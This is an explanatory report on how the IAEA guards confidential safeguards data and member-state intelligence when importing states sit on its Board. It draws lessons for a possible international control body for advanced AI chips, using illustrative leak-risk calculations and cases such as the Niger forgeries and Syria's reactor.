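# Protecting sensitive technical and intelligence information when importing states sit on control bodies

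## Control bodies, importing states and the problem of sharing secrets

A control body is an international organisation or group of states that decides on, or oversees, access to a sensitive technology. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, through which states check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It does this through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection. A control body has to show its members some evidence before they can decide anything. But some members buy the technology from others, and a few may be suspected of passing it on, which makes it difficult to share secrets with them. Governments that want international oversight of advanced AI chips would have the same problem if they gave chip-buying countries a seat on the control body.

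### Who sits on the IAEA's Board

The IAEA had 182 member states in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026). They all meet once a year in the General Conference, but a 35-state Board of Governors makes the decisions that matter here. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member of any world region that the ten leave out. The General Conference elects another 22 for two-year terms, with most seats tied to particular regions. Each state on the Board has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. The Board also appoints the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, who heads the secretariat, the permanent staff who work for the Agency and may not take instructions from any government.

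Inspectors report what they find, and the states on the Board judge those findings. Under Article XII.C of the Statute (English text reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to put things right. The Board used this power on 12 June 2025, when it found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The UK government's statement to the Board a year later, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), describes years of deliberation before that finding. It also recalls that, in his May 2025 assessment, the Director General could not rule out that nuclear material remained outside safeguards.

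Many of the governments that cast these votes are importing states, which depend on others for the controlled technology. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) lists Kuwait, Malaysia and Nigeria among the eleven members that joined in September 2026. Jordan and the Philippines joined the year before, according to the IAEA (2025). If any of these five wanted a power reactor, it would have to buy one from a supplier state, meaning a state whose firms make the controlled technology or the tools for making it.

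Developing countries wanted those seats before the Agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the argument from the archives. An early draft of the Statute reserved ten of sixteen seats for the leading contributors of assistance and nuclear material. In 1956 India's delegate warned that a Board under a few industrially advanced countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" so far. Belgium, then a principal producer of raw nuclear material, replied in effect that there would be no Agency without the producers and that they had a right to seats. The negotiators settled on 23 seats, and the elected members now outnumber the designated ones. Members adopted a further enlargement in 1999, but it has still not entered into force, which suggests that such a board's membership is hard to change once it is set.

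### Who controls AI chips

Advanced AI chips have no international control body comparable to the IAEA. A few supplier states control them through national licensing. A US firm needs a licence from the Department of Commerce to sell such chips to a restricted destination, and the Dutch and Japanese governments license exports of chipmaking machines. Supplier states exchange information in a few groupings, but each government decides on its own licences, and importing states have no vote.

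A broadened board would be a governing board for chip controls on which importing states sit beside supplier states. No such board exists, though some proposed international regimes might need one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global chip registry, export controls and production caps, using the IAEA as one of its models, but does not assume that the political will or mature technology for them exists. With no existing board to study, any account of what a broadened board could safely see has to draw on other bodies, above all the IAEA. The comparison is imperfect because states that accept IAEA safeguards have promised by treaty to let inspectors examine their records, while a country that buys chips has made no comparable promise to an international body.

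### Four kinds of secret

The secrets that pass through a control body differ in who owns them and who is harmed if they get out, so the label "confidential information" is too coarse.

Some of these secrets are in declarations by an inspected state. A state under safeguards reports its nuclear material. If it has accepted the additional protocol (a supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' rights), it also submits an expanded declaration on all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle, according to a 2002 IAEA brochure. The state is legally required to provide this information, but it has reason to worry about commercial rivals and, if it has enemies, about anyone who wants to know where its plants are.

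Firms also have secrets, such as designs, production costs and customer lists. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute between South Korea and the European Union over shipbuilding, in which South Korea refused to hand over its firms' input costs because competitors might profit from them. Outsiders could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its shipyards or hiding a violation. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret" they learn at work, but a firm will be frank with them only if it trusts them to comply.

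Sensitive information also includes what intelligence services collect by satellite, by intercepting messages or from human sources. Nobody can compel a state to share it. Under the Statute, each member is asked only for such information as would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". The state that holds the intelligence worries less about disclosing the facts than about revealing how it got them, since a photograph shows where the camera was and a quotation from a private meeting narrows down who could have reported it.

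The control body's own conclusions are also secrets. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA issued a confidential report on Iran. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described it the same day, including the fact that inspectors had still not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) covers the Board session on 19 November, where the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Tehran. By then the gist of the report had been public for six days. A suspected state that reads such a report learns what the inspectors have worked out and, from the gaps, what they have missed. Still, a body that never released its conclusions would be useless, so they are the one kind of secret it has to share.

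A single file on smuggled chips could hold a customs declaration from an importing state, serial numbers from the manufacturer, an intercepted phone call, and an analyst's judgement that the three belong together. Because these items have different owners, no single owner could release the whole file.

### The disclosure dilemma

The conflict is sharpest over intelligence, which is where Carnegie and Carson's theory starts. If a government reveals evidence that another state is breaking a rule, other governments may press the violator to stop, and potential violators may reconsider. But anyone who reads the evidence can also work out how the government got it and respond by switching telephones, moving equipment or arresting the informant. Carnegie and Carson call the resulting harm adaptation cost. A government faces a disclosure dilemma when revealing what it knows would bring both the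 benefit and the harm.

In 1978, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but they withheld the information. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington instead published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba and gained a great deal of support. But an internal memorandum of 1963 complained that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

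The dilemma is less universal than these cases suggest. A government loses little by publishing when the method is already common knowledge, when the information is too old to matter, or when the target can't adapt, for example because it can't afford to move a plant underground after learning that a satellite is watching it. A government may also see no benefit in exposure, typically when the violator is a friend. In a separate article, *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can damage the rules themselves because it raises the known rate of violation. A government that stays silent for that reason would do so however well its information was protected.

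Carnegie and Carson think that publishing intelligence with the sensitive details removed usually disappoints, for both practical and political reasons. The details that would expose a source are often the ones needed to check a claim. A peacekeeping mission told only that someone has broken a ceasefire, for example, cannot go and look. Other governments also know that the accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome, and without the details they have no evidence to counter the suspicion that they are being manipulated. An importing state with good commercial relations with the accused has good reason to ask for more detail.

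Showing the full evidence to friends alone does not work either, and the reason is arithmetic. In a note on the IAEA, Carnegie and Carson observe that American leaders might trust only a handful of Board members with raw intelligence, "say, the United Kingdom and Australia", but need votes from others, such as Ghana and Estonia. Recent votes on Iran bear this out. The resolution of June 2025 passed with 19 in favour, 3 against and 11 abstentions, according to MyJoyOnline. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, as bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) records. The same four Western governments sponsored both texts. The other 15 votes in the first case, and 19 in the second, had to come from elsewhere. (How much intelligence any of those governments had seen is another matter; the votes show only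 how many had to agree.)

Carnegie and Carson describe a third choice for a state with sensitive intelligence, between publishing it and keeping quiet. The state gives the full evidence to a few people in a trusted secretariat, who store it securely, check it against what they already have, and tell the wider membership what they conclude. If the secretariat has inspectors, it can do better by using the evidence as a tip. The inspectors visit the site and take their own samples, and the Board sees those instead of the original intelligence. This works only if the secretariat can keep secrets and member states believe it is impartial. Carnegie and Carson (2019) apply the argument to nuclear intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, and they have also tested it statistically.

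Hardly any governments will agree to give the control body its own intelligence service, because it might be used against them. The secretariat therefore depends on what states choose to share, and they share evidence against rivals much more readily than evidence against friends. Carnegie and Carson admit this and count it as a form of power, but answer that a secretariat can still assess fairly whatever it receives. That seems right for individual findings, but an importing state could accept every one of them and still object that nobody ever submits evidence against the supplier states' allies. It also has to trust a judgement based on evidence it is not allowed to read. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees risks in intelligence sharing for both the verification body and the intelligence agencies, though he regards it as critical to effective verification.

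### How the number of readers changes the decision

An illustration with invented numbers shows why the size of the audience matters so much. Let B be the benefit to a state of getting its evidence in front of the people who must act on it, C the cost to the state if the evidence leaks, and L the chance that it leaks. The state shares if

B > L × C

Suppose n people read the evidence and each of them leaks it with the same small chance q, independently of the others. All of them keep quiet with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

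L = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The table assumes that q is 0.1%, or one in a thousand, which is optimistic for most offices, and that B is 1. It gives the expected cost, L × C, for a leak that costs five times the benefit and for one that costs fifty times the benefit, as the loss of an irreplaceable source might.

| Readers (n) | Chance of a leak (L) | Expected cost if C = 5 | Expected cost if C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
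| 10 | 1.0% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 3.4% | 0.17 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.16 | 31.6 |

With C = 5, the state shares information with 35 readers and withholds it from 1,000, switching at about 223. The IAEA's 35-state Board has more than the 35 readers in that row, because governors have advisers who send papers home to a ministry. At 29 readers per delegation, a 35-state board would have more than 1,000 readers.

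With C = 50, even 35 people are too many, but ten are not, which is the basic argument for a secretariat. However, the table holds B fixed, which assumes that ten readers can achieve as much as a thousand. That is true only if the governments that never see the evidence believe what the ten readers tell them.

The formula also assumes that all readers are alike and that each acts alone, and neither assumption would hold on a real board. With 35 readers again and C = 5, if one reader works for a government that would gain from a leak and so has a 30% chance of leaking, L rises from 3.4% to 32%. The expected cost rises to 1.6, and the state withholds. That one reader adds more risk than the other 34 combined, so suspicion of a single importing state could keep evidence from the whole board.

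But dependence between readers can lower L. If the people in a delegation leak only on their government's orders, the 1,000 readers represent only 35 decisions, and with a 0.1% chance for each decision, L falls back to 3.4%. A government's chance of giving such an order may be much higher than 0.1%, though. A larger group can also raise q itself, because readers know that an investigator would soon find the culprit among five people but probably not among a thousand.

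The independence assumption also omits the shared computer system. An intruder who breaks into the server that holds the file can take it without any reader misbehaving, so shortening the list of readers does not reduce this risk. Suppose the chance of such a break-in is 2%. Cutting the list from 35 readers to ten then lowers the total risk only from 5.4% to 3.0%. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states with a reputation for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. Members kept using the system because it still kept out nearly everyone else. C therefore depends on who gets the secret as well as on whether it gets out, and a state that fears only one particular reader will care a great deal whether that reader is among the few who can break in.

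## How the IAEA protects what inspected states tell it

Suppose a firm builds a plant to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin fast to raise the share of the isotope used in reactors and bombs. The plans contain trade secrets and would help anyone who wanted to build a hidden plant. The state must still give the IAEA design information, because inspectors cannot account for uranium unless they know where it enters and leaves the plant and where some of it might stay behind. The information goes to Vienna, and part of it goes on to the Board.

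The most general protection is Article VII.F of the Statute, which bars the Director General and staff from disclosing industrial secrets or "other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. Paragraph 5 of the standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, extends this duty to the Agency as a whole. The Agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may not pass on what it obtains under the agreement to any state, organisation or person, except that it may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for safeguards work, "only to the extent necessary" for the Agency to do its job. The Board may also decide to publish summarised information on nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree.

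Iran's agreement follows this model. A letter from Iran's ambassador, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), quotes the main clauses. Because the letter is a complaint, its quotations are more reliable than its interpretations.

### What the state hands over

Paragraph 8 of the agreement also allows the Agency to require only the minimum information consistent with its responsibilities, and for a plant only what it needs to safeguard the nuclear material there. Inspectors at the centrifuge plant would need to know its capacity, the layout as far as it affects the flow of uranium, and the points where they can take measurements, but they would have no obvious need to know which alloy the rotors are made of.

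No number defines the minimum, though, and it grows with the Agency's responsibilities. After Iraq's violations came to light in 1991, states wanted the Agency to look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol therefore declares a good deal about its industry. For each export of listed equipment, for example, it reports the item, quantity, date and place of intended use. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force also had an additional protocol as of 30 June 2025.

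If a state regards a piece of design information, such as a drawing, as particularly sensitive, it can ask the Agency to examine it on the state's own premises. The state does not have to send a copy, provided that inspectors can come back and look again. Without a copy, however, the Agency loses access to the drawings as well as the plant if the state later shuts the inspectors out, and its analysts have to work from whatever the inspectors noted down. The inspectors also remember some of what they read, so they still have to keep it confidential.

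The agreement offers similar protection for machinery. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, point out that a state can ask for a special accounting zone around a process step involving commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then measure the uranium entering and leaving the zone without examining the step itself.

### What inspectors may see on site

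The Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access, and in exchange Article 7 gives the state a right to managed access, which lets it restrict what inspectors see or learn during a visit under the Protocol. The state may ask for managed access to stop the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", to meet requirements for safety or physical protection (guards, fences and locks), or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The restrictions must still let the Agency do what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

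Managed access protects the state's secrets from the inspectors. Germany had good reason to want this protection. During the 1996 negotiations, its delegate recalled the agreement of the late 1950s under which the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany kept centrifuge technology classified, and called it one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. An inspector who came home with detailed knowledge of centrifuges could undo some of the agreement's effect. Germany wanted managed access to be compulsory, but the secretariat rejected the idea.

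The negotiators, who met as Committee 24, agreed on the principle but argued about which reasons to permit. Germany proposed adding "classified" information, Mexico "confidential or restricted" information, and Australia information concerning national security. The Netherlands objected that a state could label anything it wanted as classified. The United States had used managed access in inspections with the former Soviet Union and thought it worked, but did not want it to cover everything. The committee accepted physical protection and proliferation-sensitive technology, which delegates could describe with some precision, and left out the vaguer terms.

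The state decides which items are commercially sensitive, and the Agency decides which activities it needs to carry out. If the Agency judged that it had to take samples from the centrifuge hall, the firm could cover its machines but could not use Article 7 to prevent the sampling. The text does not spell out the Agency's power to decide this. Greece proposed adding that the Agency would do what "it deems necessary", and the chairman replied that everyone already understood it that way. Rosenthal and colleagues regard the negotiating record as explicit on the point, but a state could still start a dispute over the wording.

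A more practical difficulty is that inspectors may arrive at 24 hours' notice or less, and neither the text nor the record explains how the two sides are to agree on arrangements for a large site in that time. States may name the sensitive places in advance, when they file their declarations. South Africa called this impractical because it would be almost impossible to keep the information up to date for every building. The secretariat answered that states had done it easily in field trials, and the committee made advance naming optional. Managed access also does not reduce what a state must disclose in its written declarations.

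### Who reads it in Vienna

Article 14 of the Protocol requires the Agency and the state to take account of sensitive design information when they set up communication systems. This matters more as instruments transmit data that inspectors once collected by hand. In its 2025 report, the IAEA mentions a newly approved procedure under which power reactors in the United Arab Emirates can routinely send such data remotely. The Agency gathers a considerable amount of material. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to a video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

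Paragraph 5 reserves all this information for staff who need it for their work, but many people may need it when the work is to assess a whole country. For each state, a group of staff from the Department of Safeguards evaluates all the relevant information and plans the inspections. The IAEA explained in 2025 that several levels of senior managers and a departmental committee review the resulting approach before the head of the department approves it. Not all of them need to see the centrifuge drawings, but someone has to compare the plant's design with the export records and satellite pictures to notice that they do not fit together. Keeping each item from the people who handle the others would protect the information better, but the agency would then miss the violation.

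The Agency can more easily share facts without names outside the department. In the 1990s it introduced environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and laboratories test the samples for traces of nuclear material. It wrote guidelines to keep the samples anonymous throughout the analysis, so a laboratory could report what a sample contained without learning whose plant it came from. By June 1997 inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) in 26 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

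Staff Regulation 1.06 makes secrecy a condition of employment. Members of the secretariat must exercise "the utmost discretion" on official business. They may not give any person or government information they learned through their position that the Agency has not made public, unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it. They may not use such information for private advantage, and they need the Director General's written approval to publish anything based on it. These obligations continue after they leave. According to Iran's letter, departing staff must also confirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise never to reveal confidential information they learned at the Agency.

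The IAEA can discipline an employee who discloses confidential information, but it has much less power over one who has retired. In October 1996, Brazil raised the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors. Germany had already proposed that every member state treat a breach by an Agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws, which would have given the duty of confidentiality some force in national courts, including against former employees. The committee did not include this proposal in the Protocol.

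### The confidentiality regime of 1997

States were reluctant to give the Agency so much more information without a stronger promise of secrecy. Their concern was the volume of information rather than any past scandal. Japan noted that confidential information would increase significantly, while the draft contained only a promise of "a stringent regime" and no mechanism. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, had a whole annex on confidentiality. Spain's delegate said in July 1996 that the Agency had never had a problem with confidentiality, and Rosenthal and colleagues know of no case in which it had broken paragraph 5. Iran would disagree, as its letter makes plain.

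The secretariat agreed to add detail but did not want to fix its working methods in a treaty, since it expected to keep improving them. The compromise was Article 15 of the Protocol, which requires the Agency to maintain a stringent regime against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include general principles and measures for handling such information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for "breaches or alleged breaches of confidentiality". The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. Britain wanted to delete a phrase it thought superfluous, but Germany, Iran, the United States, Turkey and Nigeria kept it in so that the same rules would clearly cover information from both the older agreements and the Protocol.

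Committee 24 drafted the Protocol on the assumption that the Board would adopt the regime first or at the same time. The secretariat therefore submitted a paper, GOV/2897, on 13 February 1997. The Board "generally endorsed" it in March, but members asked for a supplement prepared with advice from a group of experts open to all of them. The group met on 6 November under an Australian chairman, and the secretariat issued the supplement, GOV/2959, eight days later. The Board later adopted it. The Board had already approved the Protocol in May, when it also told the Director General to keep the regime up to date.

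The IAEA's confidentiality regime presumes that secrecy needs a justification, because the Agency exists partly to spread knowledge about the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Secrecy is justified for safeguards information because states have legitimate safety and proprietary interests in it. Under paragraph 8 of GOV/2897 and paragraph 12 of GOV/2959, a state may ask the Agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the Agency may not declassify it without that state's consent. This right is valuable to the centrifuge firm because the government keeps its veto even when the Director General changes. But the veto covers only the document itself. The secretariat can still use facts from it in its own reports, and the Board's papers carry a weaker marking, such as "restricted distribution" or "for official use only".

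Article 15 requires procedures for breaches but names no investigator, penalty or deadline. It leaves the secretariat and the Board to decide what should happen after a leak and who should act. South Korea had suggested that an independent commission of a few states monitor the regime and check that inspectors followed the rules. Spain had wanted the Protocol to spell out the Agency's responsibility if protection failed. Neither proposal was adopted. The secretariat referred Spain to paragraph 17 of the standard agreement, which says that claims against the Agency are to be settled under international law. An injured state could use that paragraph to argue its claim, but the paragraph doesn't provide a court to hear it. The secretariat sent the Board further papers on the regime in 1998, 1999 and 2002. The 1998 paper included notices reminding staff of their obligations.

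The General Conference returned to the subject in a September 2024 resolution, the IAEA's *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024). It urges the Director General to exercise "the highest vigilance" in protecting classified safeguards information. It also recalls the Board's request for periodic reports "in order to receive Member States' views", a phrase missing from the 2020 version that Iran's letter quotes. It refers to a secretariat report of July 2024, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2024), for the steps already taken. The paragraph on classified information concerns procedures "within the Secretariat" and contains no request to member governments.

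That wording is still the latest, because the General Conference agreed on no new safeguards resolution in 2025 or 2026. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Ulyanov sees alarming trends of crisis nature within IAEA* reports that Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, called the double failure alarming. He is not a neutral source, but Life.ru's *Постпред Ульянов* notes that the European Union's closing statement also acknowledged the failure, and RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) lists safeguards among the five traditional subjects on which delegates failed to agree in September 2026. The confidentiality regime does not depend on these resolutions, since the Board approves it, but states have lost their yearly chance to demand changes to it.

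### What reaches the Board

Very little of what most states declare goes beyond the secretariat, which summarises the year in a Safeguards Statement and a longer Safeguards Implementation Report. For 2023 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 74 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. If the centrifuge plant were in one of these states, the Board could learn of that conclusion without seeing any of the plant's design.

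A state under suspicion loses much of this protection. The Director General writes separate reports on it, and his staff hold informal technical briefings for members. These can include quantities of nuclear material down to the gram and details of how plants are built and run, because the Board cannot judge an accusation from a summary. Iran objects to that amount of detail, while the United States wants more. *U.S. Statement*, delivered in support of a draft Board resolution on Iran, argued that detailed technical reporting had become more important than ever because Iran had sent no required reports on its uranium stockpiles for more than five months. Both positions rest on paragraph 5, which allows the Agency to inform the Board "only to the extent necessary". More serious suspicions require more detail, so the states with the most reason to fear disclosure tend to have the most information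 disclosed.

The rules on publication are much tighter, and they show what a summary can conceal. Under the technical arrangements attached to Iran's agreement, the Agency may publish the amounts and types of nuclear material in "effective kilograms", together with a list of the facilities that contain it. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the standard agreement defines this unit as

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

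A stock of 100 kg enriched to 60% therefore counts as 100 × 0.6² = 36 effective kilograms, and so does a stock of 900 kg enriched to 20% (900 × 0.2² = 36). Both are classed as highly enriched uranium, so a reader with only the published figure could not tell them apart, although the first stock is much closer to weapons grade. The unit is adequate for deciding how much inspection a country needs, but a government that has to vote on whether a country is preparing a bomb needs to know both the mass and the enrichment.

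When the Board finds a violation, Article XII.C of the Statute requires it to report the matter to all members of the Agency and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. More people are therefore informed just when the information is most sensitive. Even before a finding, reports reach readers beyond the Board. The Agency distributes them through a website for governments called GovAtom, which by Iran's count had more than 1,000 users from all member states in 2021, including people who had left their missions in Vienna but still had active accounts. That averages at least five or six users per country at the Agency's present membership. The count comes from a complainant, but if it is roughly right, the thousand readers in the earlier table are a normal readership for a restricted report.

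### What binds a government that leaks

The secrecy rules refer to the Director General, the staff, the secretariat or "the Agency", but never to a member government. States' proposals in 1996 had the same emphasis. Germany wanted national laws against leaks by Agency employees, Brazil wanted action against the persons responsible for a disclosure, and South Korea proposed a commission to monitor the inspectors. The negotiators appear to have assumed that leaks would come from international officials, perhaps because each negotiator represented a government and expected to be among those reading the information.

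Iran argues in its letter that the duty of confidentiality nevertheless falls on every member and every organ of the Agency. This is plausible for the Board acting as a body, because the Board is part of the Agency. Paragraph 5 forbids the Agency to publish what it has obtained, so a Board vote to release a detailed report over the inspected state's objection is at least open to challenge. The argument is weaker against a single delegation that hands a copy to a journalist, because a safeguards agreement is a treaty between the Agency and the inspected state, and other governments are not parties to it. If the leak caused damage, the inspected state would probably have to direct its claim at the Agency rather than at the government that leaked the report.

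The only sanction in the Statute that could in theory apply to a leak is suspension. The General Conference may suspend a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it, by a two-thirds majority and on the Board's recommendation. But someone would first have to identify a provision that the leak violated, and then prove which government was responsible. Members promise to fulfil their obligations under the Statute in good faith, but that promise is too general to settle whether a leak violates it. National secrecy laws may deter an individual diplomat, though not one acting on instructions.

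A marking such as "for official use only" is therefore mainly a request. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board's resolution of 20 November, carries those words, but anyone can read it on the website Iran Watch. This does not prove a leak, since the Agency may have released the text later, and a resolution contains few secrets anyway. The Director General's reports contain more detail and go to the same governments, which keep them confidential only as long as they think it is in their interest.

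## How the IAEA receives and tests intelligence from member states

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that a state had declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement and was regularly inspected, but it was running a secret programme to enrich uranium, much of it in places that inspectors never visited. The programme became known only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and other governments told them where to look.

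### The lesson of Iraq

Hans Blix, then Director General, raised the use of intelligence from member states with the Board on 5 December 1991. He argued that an Agency that relied on what officials in Baghdad told it would have been a "paper tiger". He wanted it to examine everything available, including what governments collected through "national means", a diplomatic term for intelligence. He admitted that governments might have ulterior reasons for supplying such material, but thought that ignoring it would be a bigger mistake, since official information isn't always true either. Maslov and Ustinov (2020) recount the debate in *IAEA Verification Activities*. Both are Russian diplomats in Vienna who write in a personal capacity but favour Moscow's position.

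Blix proposed a unit of two specialists who would report directly to him. They would receive and analyse the intelligence and advise him whether to use it, so very few people would read it. The Agency could begin by asking the state concerned for an explanation.

Western governments supported him, but the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus, did not. Its members feared that the IAEA would become another Interpol, working from national intelligence files and making espionage respectable. They also argued that whoever had exported nuclear equipment to Iraq was equally responsible for the violation.

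On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to obtain additional information and visit additional places. It also decided that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. But it did not adopt Blix's request that all members hand over what they knew about violations elsewhere, so sharing intelligence remained voluntary, though the practice grew. By May 1993 Blix had told the Board that his staff had begun collecting safeguards information from members, and in 2010 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that states with concerns about another's compliance should share the information they had.

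### From a briefing to a conclusion

When a government's intelligence service learns that another country is enriching uranium at an undeclared factory, the government will typically send someone to Vienna to brief a few IAEA officials in person. The visitor may leave documents behind or only show them. Either way, the intelligence is subject to originator control, which means the government that supplied it decides who else may see it. Without that government's permission, the IAEA cannot copy the file for the Board or show it to the accused state.

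Much of the intelligence the IAEA receives from member states is sanitised, meaning the supplier has removed details that would reveal its source or method. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, points out that a government will degrade photographs of a secret site before offering them, which makes them harder to authenticate. Blurring the images conceals the camera's capabilities but can also hide signs of forgery.

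The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the most detailed official account of how the Agency handles intelligence from member states. The Agency classes intelligence as third-party information, meaning information about a state that comes from neither that state nor the Agency's own inspections. The Department of Safeguards keeps its information on a network separate from the rest of the Agency's, logs all activity there, and locks classified papers in safes inside secure offices. A claim goes to the evaluation group for the country concerned, led by a country officer.

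Analysts first ask whether a claim is internally consistent and technically possible, then look for information to compare it with. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank, lists what a state's dossier may contain: the state's own declarations, inspection results, commercial satellite images, databases on nuclear trade and trafficking, and intelligence. For example, if one country reports shipping uranium to another, the second country's records should show it arriving. A state's declared stock of depleted uranium should fit the Agency's directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical machines use the metal as shielding. If a sample from a site contains particles that don't match the declared work, the analysts check for a mislabelled sample or contamination before they suspect the state.

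How much a second source adds depends on whether it is independent. To put invented numbers on it, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the factory is enriching uranium, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report from a member state arrives that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × 3 = 3/4

or a probability of 43%. A second report of the same quality raises the odds to 9/4, or 69%, but only if it comes from a different source. If both governments got the story from the same informant, the second report adds nothing and the figure stays at 43%. Originator control makes these two situations hard to tell apart, because each supplier withholds exactly the details that would show where its report came from. A sample taken by inspectors doesn't have this problem. If it had a 60% chance of testing positive at a guilty site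 and 5% at an innocent one, a positive result would multiply the original odds by 12 and bring the probability to 75%, without any help from the informant.

If the claim passes these checks, the Agency asks the accused state about it. The IAEA says this is always its first follow-up step and settles the matter in most cases. If it doesn't, inspectors may request a visit. The evaluation group records its findings in a report, and after internal review a committee recommends conclusions to the Director General, who informs the Board. The Agency acknowledges that some third-party information has proved accurate and some has not been credible, but it gives no count of either.

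Third-party information is a very small part of what the Agency receives. In 2014 the Agency said it received around 700,000 nuclear accounting entries a year, compared with about 150 reports of refused nuclear-related purchase enquiries. Those few reports can still be important, because states do not submit accounts for plants they are hiding. However, Maslov and Ustinov overstate the role of third-party information when they claim it was the basis for almost all the Board's non-compliance decisions, listing Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's new government itself reported a plutonium experiment from the Ceaușescu years, and Libya had publicly renounced its weapons programme before the Board acted.

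### Niger and Syria

The IAEA's best-known success in testing intelligence was exposing a forgery. In 2002 and early 2003, the American and British governments alleged that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. The Agency asked for evidence, and in February 2003 the United States handed over copies of apparent correspondence about a sale by Niger. Analysts compared the letterheads, wording and signatures with genuine papers from Niger's government. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. Another referred to a constitution that Niger had already replaced. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic, but the invasion of Iraq still began thirteen days later.

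The check worked because the Agency had whole documents, with names and dates that anyone could look up. If Washington had supplied only a sanitised summary, the Agency would have had nothing to compare with the public record. Britain stood by its own allegation, which it said was based on separate intelligence from a foreign service. Under originator control, Britain could not pass that intelligence on, so the Agency could neither confirm nor refute it.

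In the Syrian case the intelligence was probably right, but it came too late. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007. American officials briefed the IAEA seven and a half months later, on 24 April 2008, with photographs that appeared to show the inside of a nearly finished reactor. By then Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building on the site. ElBaradei publicly objected to both the bombing and the delay.

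Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium that didn't match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, which the Agency thought improbable. After Syria refused further access, the analysts had to rely on satellite images, procurement records and what they could infer about the building's size and water supply. In 2011 Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, reported that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. A briefing before the bombing might have let inspectors ask to see the building intact, but it might also have warned Syria, which is presumably one reason nobody gave one.

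### The "alleged studies" and the 2011 annex

In 2005 the United States showed IAEA officials material that, according to press reports, came from an Iranian laptop. The material described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. The Agency called these activities the "alleged studies". In May 2008 ElBaradei reported that the Agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies.

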